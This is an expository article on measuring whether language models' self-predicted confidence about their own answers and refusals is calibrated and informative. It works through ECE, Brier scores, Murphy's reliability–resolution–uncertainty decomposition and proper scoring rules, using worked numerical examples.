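# Why calibrated self-predictions of AI models also need resolution

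## How a model's confidence about itself is elicited and checked

A self-prediction is a statement that a language model makes, in a separate query, about its own answer or behavior on a given input. It often includes a probability, the model's self-predicted confidence, such as an 80% chance that an answer is correct or a 20% chance that the model will refuse a request. An evaluator can run the model on that input and compare its behavior with the prediction. The usual test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events that the model gives a 70% probability should occur 70% of the time.

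A model that answers 70% of a set of questions correctly and outputs "70%" as its confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use this case to show that calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions and doesn't identify which individual answers are right. The 70% is the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome in the test set, and a predictor that gives the base rate for every case is called a base-rate predictor.

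### Answers and behavior

A model can predict whether its answer is correct either after answering or before. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied both kinds of prediction in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For P(True), they sampled an answer from the model, showed it back to the model and took the probability that the model assigned to its being correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained a small classifier on top of the model to output the probability of success from the question alone. The model can check a proposed answer for P(True), but for P(IK) it has to anticipate how well it will do. Kadavath and colleagues treat P(IK) as a question about the model itself, though they concede in a footnote that a model might only be learning how hard a question is in general.

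Other self-predictions are about what the model will do, often in response to prompts that may have no correct answer. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, shows a model a request and has it predict, yes or no, whether it will refuse, with a confidence from 1 to 5. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, have models predict rates, such as how often they will abandon a correct answer when the user pushes back. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, put a multiple-choice question inside a hypothetical ("suppose you were asked the following") and ask the model whether its answer would be either B or D.

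That last question is indirect because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and just answer, which would involve no prediction. Binder and colleagues therefore ask for a property of the output, such as its second character or whether it is an even number. They also bar the model from writing out its reasoning first, so it can't draft the answer in text and read the property off the draft.

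*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts predictions about behavior, such as "I would refuse this request but not that one", in the same taxonomy of self-descriptions as predictions about correctness, such as "my accuracy on math questions is about 70%". Both have to match what the model does over many inputs. To check predictions about correctness, an evaluator needs an answer key from outside the model, while checking predictions about behavior takes only a record of what the model did and a rule for classifying it.

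A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an evaluator with access to those probabilities can use them as a confidence signal. The evaluator can also prompt the model to write a figure, such as "80%". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that one signal can be well calibrated while the other is poorly calibrated, so evaluators can't assume that a result for one applies to the other. Users, and any software that acts on the model's output, normally see only the written text.

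### Running the model separately

To check a self-prediction, the evaluator runs the model on the same input in a fresh context that excludes the earlier query and the prediction. If a prediction such as "I will refuse" stayed in the conversation, it could influence the model's response to the request, and agreement between the two would prove little.

The evaluator then has to classify the response. Gondil sorts responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and counts the first two as refusals. Measured accuracy depends on this choice. It changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models when Gondil counted only full refusals.

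One run may not be enough to check a model's prediction about itself. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable token at every step, so a single run more or less settles what it does. Binder and colleagues check most of their predictions this way. At higher temperatures the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. If a model refuses a request in 6 runs out of 10, a prediction of 60% is exactly right, but a single run can't confirm it because it shows only whether the model refused that time.

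Repeated sampling replaces the single outcome with a rate. Kadavath and colleagues define the ground truth for P(IK) as the fraction of answers, sampled at temperature 1, that are correct. Pres and colleagues write the general form for a model that states a probability $q$ before answering. If the model then answers the question $N$ times, and $a_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the evaluator computes

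$$\text{score}\left(q,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right)$$

so the stated probability meets an average over runs. A rate can also pool related questions. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations the unit is a subject from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer in that subject under pushback.

A refusal rate estimated from a few runs is still imprecise. With 10 independent runs and a true rate of 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. Gondil computes each request's refusal rate over the original wording and two paraphrases. Three runs can only yield 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a rate between 40% and 60% is almost impossible. The scarcity of such rates in Gondil's data is therefore weak evidence that refusals are seldom ambiguous. Paraphrasing also makes it unclear whether a changed response comes from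 the new wording or from chance.

### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

One invented example illustrates all the measures. Two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first reports 70% confidence on every question. The second reports 95% confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right. It reports 50% on the other 40 and gets 16 right.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

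$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In words: among all answers given confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. Of 100 predictions at 80%, 80 should be right. For behavior the same condition applies with "the model refuses" in place of "the answer is correct". The first model meets it. The second does not, because only 90% of its 95% answers are right and only 40% of its 50% answers.

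To draw a reliability diagram, the evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence and plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis against its observed frequency on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The first model has a single point on the diagonal, while the second has two points slightly below it. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few predictions.

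Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the weighted average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency across bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of a bin's predictions that came true, and conf is their average stated confidence. The sum is 0 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07 for the second.

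So the model whose confidence is useless for telling answers apart gets the better ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that any predictor can push ECE toward zero simply by stating the overall accuracy. ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Ratings from 1 to 5, like Gondil's, must be converted to probabilities before ECE can be computed, and the result depends on the probability assigned to each rating.

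### The Brier score, proper scoring rules and AUROC

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

with $y_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% prediction costs 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, so the first model scores 0.21. The second scores about 0.156. The ranking has flipped, because the second model's confident answers are mostly right and its hesitant ones mostly wrong, and this outweighs its slight overconfidence. (How much each of the two contributes is what the decomposition of the score works out.)

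A self-prediction's score depends on whether the evaluator compares it with single runs or with a rate. In the earlier example of a request that the model refuses in 6 runs out of 10, a prediction of 60% earns an average Brier score of 0.24 against the individual runs and a squared error of 0 against the rate. The 0.24 comes from randomness in the model's behavior, which no forecast can remove. Two evaluations that differ on this point will therefore give very different scores to equally good self-predictions.

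The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the probability it believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards and write the condition as

$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$$

where $S(P,Q)$ is the expected reward for stating $P$ when the forecaster's actual belief is $Q$. The rule is strictly proper if only $P = Q$ attains the maximum. For the Brier score, a penalty, the inequality turns around. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while 50% gives 0.25 and 100% gives 0.30, so honesty is the best policy. Compare the plain absolute difference between probability and outcome. It looks just as reasonable, but the expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating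 100%, which rewards exaggeration.

ECE fails differently, because it can improve when predictions become less informative. If the second model's two confidence levels were replaced with a constant 70%, its ECE would improve from 0.07 to 0, while its Brier score would worsen from 0.156 to 0.21. Training or selecting models on ECE alone therefore rewards this change.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the cases are ranked. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The positive cases are the right answers in a correctness check and the refused requests in a refusal check. The first model's cases are all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. The second model has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs of one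 right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,296 pairs and 708 are tied, so the AUROC is 0.79. If the model had given 60% and 10% instead of 95% and 50%, its AUROC would still be 0.79 but its calibration would be very poor, so a high AUROC does not show that the stated percentages can be taken at face value.

### What people want the reports for

People most often use a model's confidence to decide whether to trust an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. One is less confident on the answers it gets wrong, so its users know which answers to check. The other is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, so its users have to check everything or nothing.

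Routing automates that decision. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand control to human doctors when its confidence is low, and Gondil proposes sending a model's uncertain refusal predictions to human review. In agent systems, low confidence can trigger a question to the user before the next step. All of these need a threshold, and if a model outputs 70% every time, any threshold will send either every case to a person or none.

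The more ambitious hope is to use self-predictions to learn what a model would do in situations that take too much work to construct. Blandfort and Pawar have in mind long tasks, tool use and interactions among several parties, where tests are hard to build, behavior is hard to measure faithfully, and developers may be tempted to rely on the model's own account. These developers want to know which situations are risky. Predicting the same rate for every situation doesn't help with that, and it scores zero on Blandfort and Pawar's main measure, the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

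This last use also depends on extrapolation more than the other two do, because an evaluator can check self-predictions only where somebody has measured the behavior. Extrapolation is especially unreliable for a base-rate predictor, since its calibration depends on the mix of cases in the test set. If the model that always outputs 70% is given harder questions and answers 40% of them correctly, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30.

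## How a proper score divides into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In the earlier example, the slightly overconfident model got a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one because it sorted its answers well. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published an identity that splits the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for sorting the cases, and a remainder that depends only on the test set. With it, we can calculate exactly how much the sorting improved the model's score and how much the overconfidence worsened it. The identity works for any stated probability, and *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies it to language models' ratings of their own answers.

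### Murphy's identity for yes-or-no outcomes

The derivation groups the cases by the probability they received. Suppose a predictor uses only $K$ different probabilities, $p_1, \dots, p_K$. For each of them:

- $w_k$ is the share of all cases that received the probability $p_k$;
- $f_k$ is the frequency of the event among those cases.

The base rate is the weighted average of the group frequencies, $\bar{y} = \sum_k w_k f_k$.

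Within group $k$, the event happens in a share $f_k$ of the cases, and each of these costs $(1-p_k)^2$. It fails to happen in the rest, which cost $p_k^2$ each. The average penalty in the group is therefore

$$f_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-f_k)\,p_k^2 = p_k^2 - 2p_kf_k + f_k$$

Adding and subtracting $f_k^2$ turns the right-hand side into

$$(p_k-f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$$

The squared term is the cost of stating the wrong probability for the group. The other term is there because the group is mixed. It vanishes only if the event always happens in the group or never does, and no choice of $p_k$ can change it. Averaging over all groups gives

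$$\text{BS} = \sum_k w_k(p_k-f_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k f_k(1-f_k)$$

What remains is to compare the last sum with its value if all the cases were in one group. Because the $f_k$ average to $\bar{y}$, their variance is

$$\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar{y})^2 = \sum_k w_k f_k^2 - \bar{y}^2$$

and so

$$\sum_k w_k f_k(1-f_k) = \bar{y} - \sum_k w_k f_k^2 = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) - \sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar{y})^2$$

Substituting this into the Brier score yields Murphy's identity:

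$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra in the same order. The identity is exact if the predictor uses a limited set of values. An evaluator has to bin continuous probabilities first, which introduces errors. Outcomes with more than two categories also require a sum over the categories.

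The reliability term has an unfortunate name, because a high value means poor calibration. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) suggest calling it "miscalibration" instead, and they call the resolution term "discrimination". On a reliability diagram, the reliability term is the weighted average squared distance of the points from the diagonal. Resolution is their weighted average squared distance from a horizontal line at the base rate, so a flat row of points means little resolution.

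The stated probabilities $p_k$ appear only in the reliability term. Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the forecast affects resolution only by determining which group each case belongs to. Any two predictors that sort the cases into the same groups therefore have the same resolution, whatever probabilities they assign to them.

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, not on the predictor. It is 0.25 when the event happens half the time, 0.21 at a base rate of 70% and 0.09 at 90%. This makes Brier scores from different test sets hard to compare, because a lower score may only mean that the outcomes were more lopsided. Uncertainty is also the upper limit for resolution, because the difference between them, $\sum_k w_k f_k(1-f_k)$, can't be negative. Resolution reaches this limit only if the event either always or never happens within each group.

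For the overconfident model, which gave 95% to answers that were 90% right and 50% to answers that were 40% right, the reliability term is 0.0055 and the resolution is 0.06. Overconfidence therefore worsened its score by about a tenth as much as sorting the answers improved it. Merkle and Hartman note that, because of the identity, if two forecasters have the same Brier score on the same cases, neither can be better on both reliability and resolution.

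### A constant prediction has no resolution

Suppose a predictor gives the same probability $c$ for every case. Then there is only one group, with $w_1 = 1$, and the frequency in that group is the frequency in the whole test set, $f_1 = \bar{y}$. The resolution is

$$1 \cdot (\bar{y}-\bar{y})^2 = 0$$

for any value of $c$. The reliability term is $(c-\bar{y})^2$, so the Brier score is

$$\text{BS} = (c-\bar{y})^2 + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

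With a base rate of 70%, a constant prediction of 90% scores 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. If $c$ equals the base rate, the reliability term is also zero, leaving only uncertainty. Merkle and Hartman describe uncertainty as the score of a "base rate judge". A perfectly calibrated constant prediction therefore gets the best score any constant can get, but doing so requires no knowledge of individual cases.

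### Four predictors on the same 1,000 cases

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Four predictors each estimate the probability that each answer is correct. Predictor A gives 0.7 every time. B, C and D all split the questions into the same two groups, one of 600 questions with 540 correct answers and one of 400 with 160 correct, but each assigns the groups a different pair of probabilities.

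| Predictor | Probability on the 600 | Probability on the 400 | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.009 | 0.06 | 0.159 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.214 | 0.069 | 0.06 | 0.219 |

The observed frequencies are 0.9 and 0.4 for B, C and D alike, so all of them have the same resolution:

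$$0.6\,(0.9-0.7)^2 + 0.4\,(0.4-0.7)^2 = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06$$

The gaps between C's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies are 0.09 and 0.10. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.094, and its reliability term is 0.6 × 0.09² + 0.4 × 0.10² ≈ 0.009. For D, whose gaps are 0.09 and 0.40, the same calculations give an ECE of 0.214 and a reliability term of about 0.069.

A and B both have an ECE of zero, although only B's confidence helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. A, the constant prediction, also has a lower ECE than C, even though C's Brier score is better by 0.051. *Beyond Confidence* describes ECE as the "mean absolute analog" of the reliability term. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, while the reliability term averages their squares. The Brier score also includes resolution, which ECE leaves out. Because the gaps are squared, moderate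 ones add little to the Brier score. The reliability term always lies between the square of the ECE and the ECE, and for C it is close to the square.

D sorts its answers as well as B and C do, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its Brier score is slightly worse than A's. It gives 80% confidence to answers that are right 40% of the time, and this error alone adds 0.064 to the score, more than D's resolution subtracts.

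Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast "useful" only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, and gives an example that fails this test because of one bad value. The event's true probability is 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55, each equally often. The forecast is exactly right for the first five but gives 1 instead of 0.55. Its resolution is about 0.029 and its reliability term about 0.034, so always forecasting the average probability, 0.3, would have scored better.

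### Siegert's derivation by recalibration

Murphy's own proof was long and partly geometrical. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gets the same result by scoring three sets of predictions on the same outcomes:

- $p$, the predictions as issued;
- $q$, a recalibrated version in which the observed frequency $f_k$ of each group replaces the stated probability $p_k$;
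- $r$, the base rate $\bar{y}$ for every case.

Write $B(\cdot)$ for the Brier score. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

$$B(p) = \bigl[B(p)-B(q)\bigr] - \bigl[B(r)-B(q)\bigr] + B(r)$$

which is trivially true. The claim is that the bracketed differences are Murphy's reliability and resolution, while $B(r)$ is his uncertainty. The algebra of the previous derivation proves it quickly. If a predictor states any value $v$ for group $k$, the group's average penalty is $(v-f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$. Putting in $p_k$, $f_k$ and $\bar{y}$ for $v$ produces the penalties of the three sets. The remainder $f_k(1-f_k)$ is common to all of them and cancels in each difference, which leaves

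$$B(p)-B(q) = \sum_k w_k(p_k-f_k)^2, \qquad B(r)-B(q) = \sum_k w_k(\bar{y}-f_k)^2$$

That $B(r) = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ follows from the result for constant predictions.

Predictor B is the recalibrated version of both C and D, and A is the base-rate reference. C's reliability term is its score minus B's (0.159 − 0.150 = 0.009), and its resolution is A's score minus B's (0.210 − 0.150 = 0.060). Reliability is how much recalibrating the predictions would improve the score, and resolution is how much the recalibrated predictions would beat the base rate.

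D's predictions are therefore easy to correct. An evaluator who has seen enough of D's record can read its 0.99 as 0.9 and its 0.8 as 0.4, which turns D into B. This works on new questions only if the two observed frequencies stay the same. The correction doesn't help A, because the observed frequency for its 0.7 predictions is already 0.7.

Siegert also applies the method to forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the one before, for the years 1983 to 2009. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.139, compared with 0.241 for the base rate. Recalibrating by group frequencies lowered the score to 0.116, which implies a resolution of 0.125. Recalibrating with a logistic curve lowered it only to 0.128, which implies a resolution of 0.113. The original score is 0.139 either way, but its division between reliability and resolution depends somewhat on the recalibration method.

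### The Brier skill score

A skill score expresses the improvement over a reference predictor as a share of the largest improvement possible. For the Brier score a perfect predictor gets 0, and the usual reference is the base-rate predictor, whose score is the uncertainty term (UNC). With REL for the reliability term and RES for resolution,

$$\text{BSS} = \frac{\text{UNC}-\text{BS}}{\text{UNC}-0} = \frac{\text{UNC}-(\text{REL}-\text{RES}+\text{UNC})}{\text{UNC}} = \frac{\text{RES}-\text{REL}}{\text{UNC}}$$

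A's skill is 0, B's is 0.29, C's is 0.24 and D's is −0.04. Dividing by uncertainty removes much of the advantage of an easy test set. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% gets a Brier score of 0.09, which looks much better than B's 0.150, but its skill is zero.

A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research organization, warns that the skill score is unstable on small data sets, especially for rare events. Part of the reason is that the score's denominator, uncertainty, is small when events are rare. If a model refuses 2% of requests, uncertainty is only 0.0196, and a constant prediction of 10% has a skill of −0.33 although it is off by just 8 percentage points. The guide adds that the skill score, unlike the Brier score, isn't strictly proper. Its denominator usually comes from the same outcomes being predicted.

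Randomness in single runs also limits the skill score, because no forecast can remove it. Suppose the model refuses each of the 600 requests in B's first group on 90% of runs and each of the 400 in its second group on 40% of runs. B then gives the exact refusal probability for every request, but its skill score against single runs is only 0.29.

B's skill rises to 1 when its predictions are scored against refusal rates from many runs instead of yes-or-no outcomes. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, derives Murphy's terms from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the outcome into a part between groups and a part within them. The law also holds for rates, and the uncertainty term is then the variance of the rates. In the example, that variance is 0.06, and all of it is between B's two groups.

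The base rate is often too easy a reference to beat. Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever simple forecast people would use without the predictor. For temperature data with a warming trend, he replaced the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous year's temperature. Resolution, measured with a score for forecasts of continuous quantities, dropped from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees because the better reference already captured some of the forecast's information.

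*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses prediction-market prices as its reference. An agent's advantage over the market is its gain in resolution plus its reduction in the reliability term. An agent with more resolution than the market can still score worse if it is poorly calibrated. For scoring a model's confidence in its exam answers, the model's average accuracy in each subject would be a stricter reference than its overall accuracy, and easy to compute.

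### Any proper score

Nothing so far depends much on squared errors. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score splits in the same way, for any finite number of outcome categories. (For two categories, he credits DeGroot and Fienberg with an earlier proof.)

Let $S(p,y)$ be the penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $s(p,f)$ be the expected penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcomes follow the distribution $f$. Bröcker defines two quantities:

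$$e(f) = s(f,f), \qquad d(p,f) = s(p,f)-s(f,f)$$

The entropy $e(f)$ is the penalty that remains when the prediction $p$ equals $f$. The divergence $d(p,f)$ is the extra penalty for predicting $p$ instead of $f$, and for a strictly proper score it is positive unless $p=f$. For the Brier score, the entropy is $f(1-f)$ and the divergence is $(p-f)^2$, which are the two terms of the group penalty in Murphy's derivation.

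Now let $f$ be the distribution of outcomes among the cases that received the prediction $p$. Those cases have an average penalty of $e(f)+d(p,f)$, so over the whole test set

$$\mathbb{E}[S(p,y)] = \mathbb{E}[e(f)] + \mathbb{E}[d(p,f)]$$

To split $\mathbb{E}[e(f)]$ further, consider the base-rate prediction $\bar{y}$. Its expected penalty is linear in $f$, and the $f$'s average to $\bar{y}$, so

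$$\mathbb{E}[s(\bar{y},f)] = s(\bar{y},\bar{y}) = e(\bar{y})$$

Since $s(\bar{y},f)$ is also $e(f)+d(\bar{y},f)$, it follows that $\mathbb{E}[e(f)] = e(\bar{y}) - \mathbb{E}[d(\bar{y},f)]$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S(p,y)] = \underbrace{e(\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(\bar{y},f)]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(p,f)]}_{\text{reliability}}$$

For the base-rate predictor, both $p$ and $f$ equal $\bar{y}$, so both divergences are zero. It therefore has no resolution under any strictly proper score.

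The most common alternative to the Brier score is the log score, minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Here $e$ is the Shannon entropy and $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) sets the two decompositions side by side. Resolution under the log score is

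$$\sum_k w_k\left[f_k\ln\frac{f_k}{\bar{y}} + (1-f_k)\ln\frac{1-f_k}{1-\bar{y}}\right]$$

which is the mutual information between prediction and outcome: the average amount by which knowing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the outcome. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For B, the entropy of the outcomes is 0.611 nats before anybody looks at the prediction. It is 0.325 within the group of 600 and 0.673 within the group of 400, a weighted average of 0.464. The difference, 0.147 nats, is B's resolution, and C and D share it.

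*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives an example in which the loss is larger. An event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half, and a predictor gives 50% every time. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but a better one could have removed 0.368 of the 0.693 nats of uncertainty.

The log scores of A, B, C and D are 0.611, 0.464, 0.559 and 0.704, which puts them in the same order as their Brier scores. The two scores don't always agree. If C gave 0.999 instead of 0.99 to the group of 600, its Brier score would rise only from 0.159 to 0.160, still much better than A's. Its log score would rise to 0.692, worse than A's, because each of the 60 wrong answers in that group would score 6.9 nats. Bröcker cautions that the ranking of badly calibrated forecasts is not settled in general, even when one of them contains all the information in the other. D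 and A are such a pair. Anybody who has D's predictions can produce A's by ignoring them, yet A scores better.

He does, however, prove an ordering for resolution alone. If one set of predictions is a function of another, it can't have more resolution than the other under any strictly proper score. A rule that maps each stated probability to a new one therefore never adds resolution. It keeps all the resolution if different values stay different, and can lose some if it merges them. So recalibrating after the fact can correct the stated probabilities, but it can't make an uninformative confidence signal informative unless it uses information beyond those probabilities.

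### Varied predictions need not be informative

Varied predictions don't guarantee resolution, which measures how much the frequency of the outcome changes with the prediction. A model that answers 70% every time has no resolution, but neither does one whose answers range from 5% to 95% if the predicted event happens equally often after each answer.

Forecasters call the first property sharpness, the tendency to give probabilities near 0 or 1 rather than near the average. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) notes that sharpness, unlike resolution, is a property of the forecasts alone. A common measure of sharpness is the variance of the stated probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proves that resolution under the Brier score is the variance of the recalibrated probabilities. The two variances are equal for a perfectly calibrated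 predictor such as B, for which both are 0.06. Without calibration, either variance can be larger.

A predictor that tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 questions, giving 0.9 for heads and 0.5 for tails, makes predictions with a variance of 0.04. About 70% of the answers are correct in each group, so its resolution is about zero, its reliability term is 0.04 and its Brier score is 0.25, worse than A's. D's two probabilities, 0.99 and 0.8, have a variance of only 0.009, but its resolution is 0.06 because the share of correct answers differs a great deal between its two groups.

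The random-guessing baseline in *Foresight Arena* has a very large reliability term and almost no resolution. If the guesses are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected Brier score is 1/3 whatever the outcomes are. The uncertainty term can't exceed 0.25, so at least 0.083 of that score must come from miscalibration.

Vieira offers a decomposition in which forecast variance appears explicitly. With $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_Y$ for the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes, $\sigma_{FY}$ for their covariance and $\mu_F$, $\mu_Y$ for their means,

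$$\text{BS} = (\sigma_F-\sigma_Y)^2 + 2(\sigma_F\sigma_Y-\sigma_{FY}) + (\mu_F-\mu_Y)^2$$

No term can be negative. For predictor A, which has the right mean and no variance, the entire 0.21 is in the first term because its forecasts vary too little. The coin-tossing predictor reduces that term to 0.067, but its second term is 0.183 because its variation is unrelated to the outcomes. Varying the predictions more helps only if the variation tracks the outcomes.

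Resolution doesn't measure whether predictions point in the right direction. If a predictor swapped B's two predictions, giving 0.4 to the group of 600 and 0.9 to the group of 400, the groups would be the same and resolution would stay at 0.06. The reliability term would be 0.25 and the Brier score 0.40, and AUROC would fall from 0.79 to 0.21. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is always certain and always wrong. Its resolution equals the uncertainty, which is the maximum, while its reliability term is 1. This makes sense if resolution measures what a user could extract after recalibration, since a source known to be always wrong is as useful as one that is always right. Reports of resolution should therefore include the reliability term or the total score.

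The term "sharpness" has more than one meaning. Bröcker uses it in a footnote as another name for the resolution term. Vieira follows an older usage, in which it means the average variance of outcomes within groups. This equals uncertainty minus resolution, so a lower value is better. A claim that a model's confidence is "sharp" could refer to any of three quantities.

*Beyond Confidence* asked models to rate several aspects of their work on a question, including confidence, ability and effort. The effort ratings covered the whole scale and varied far more than the other two. To find out whether effort is also the better predictor of a correct answer, one has to group the answers by rating and see whether accuracy differs between the groups, because the wider spread alone doesn't show this.

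## Three views of what a confidence check should require

Murphy's identity separates poor calibration from poor resolution, but it doesn't determine which should make a model fail a confidence check. In the earlier example, predictor A has perfect calibration and no resolution, while D has good resolution and poor calibration. Some researchers want a check to require calibration, and others want it to require resolution as well. A third possible view is that one proper score is enough, as long as the evaluator compares it with the base-rate predictor's score.

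### Calibration as the requirement

The case for calibration is that a stated probability should match how often answers given that probability are right. Many uncertainty scores for language models merely tend to be higher when the answer is right, so a system can do little with them except withhold answers that score below some cutoff. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) argue in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* that a calibrated probability of correctness can be used for this and also to calculate expected utility, weighing the gain from a right answer against the loss from a wrong one.

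Such a calculation comes with a guarantee. Suppose that using a right answer gains 1 and using a wrong one costs $L$. A user who acts on an answer with confidence $p$ expects to gain

$$p - L(1-p)$$

If the model is calibrated, a share $p$ of such answers is right, so this is also what the user gets on average. The guarantee holds for any $L$, and the user doesn't need to know how the model arrives at its numbers. AUROC depends only on the ranking and gives no such guarantee, which is why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful for deployment. They also checked the public technical reports and model cards of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

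An older argument is that calibration is part of having sensible probabilities at all. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. "Coherent" means that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, including when new outcomes come in. Such a forecaster is certain, for example, that in the long run it will not rain on 60% of the days to which it gave a 30% chance of rain. Dawid considered the implications "destructive" for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster may well fail a test it was certain of passing.

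The theorem applies to forecasters who learn each outcome before they make the next forecast. A language model that answers thousands of questions in separate contexts doesn't get this feedback. Without it, even a coherent forecaster can expect some miscalibration. For example, if the questions are all harder than they look, its errors will all go in the same direction.

### Calibration without knowledge

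Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that hedges on every answer as a calibration failure, because its hedging gives users no useful signal. But by their own definition, such a model may be perfectly calibrated. It lacks resolution.

The base-rate predictor has to know the base rate, and it goes wrong when that rate changes. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who randomizes can do without this knowledge and still bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on any sequence of events.

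To state this exactly, let $C_t$ be Murphy's reliability term for the first $t$ forecasts. The theorem is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a randomized forecasting rule such that, on every sequence of outcomes and for all large enough $t$,

$$\Pr(C_t < \varepsilon) > 1-\varepsilon$$

It has these conditions:

- The forecaster chooses from a finite grid of probabilities, such as whole percentages. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a finer grid.
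- The forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast.
- Nature may react to all earlier forecasts and outcomes, but not to the forecaster's current random draw.
- The guarantee is about the long run.

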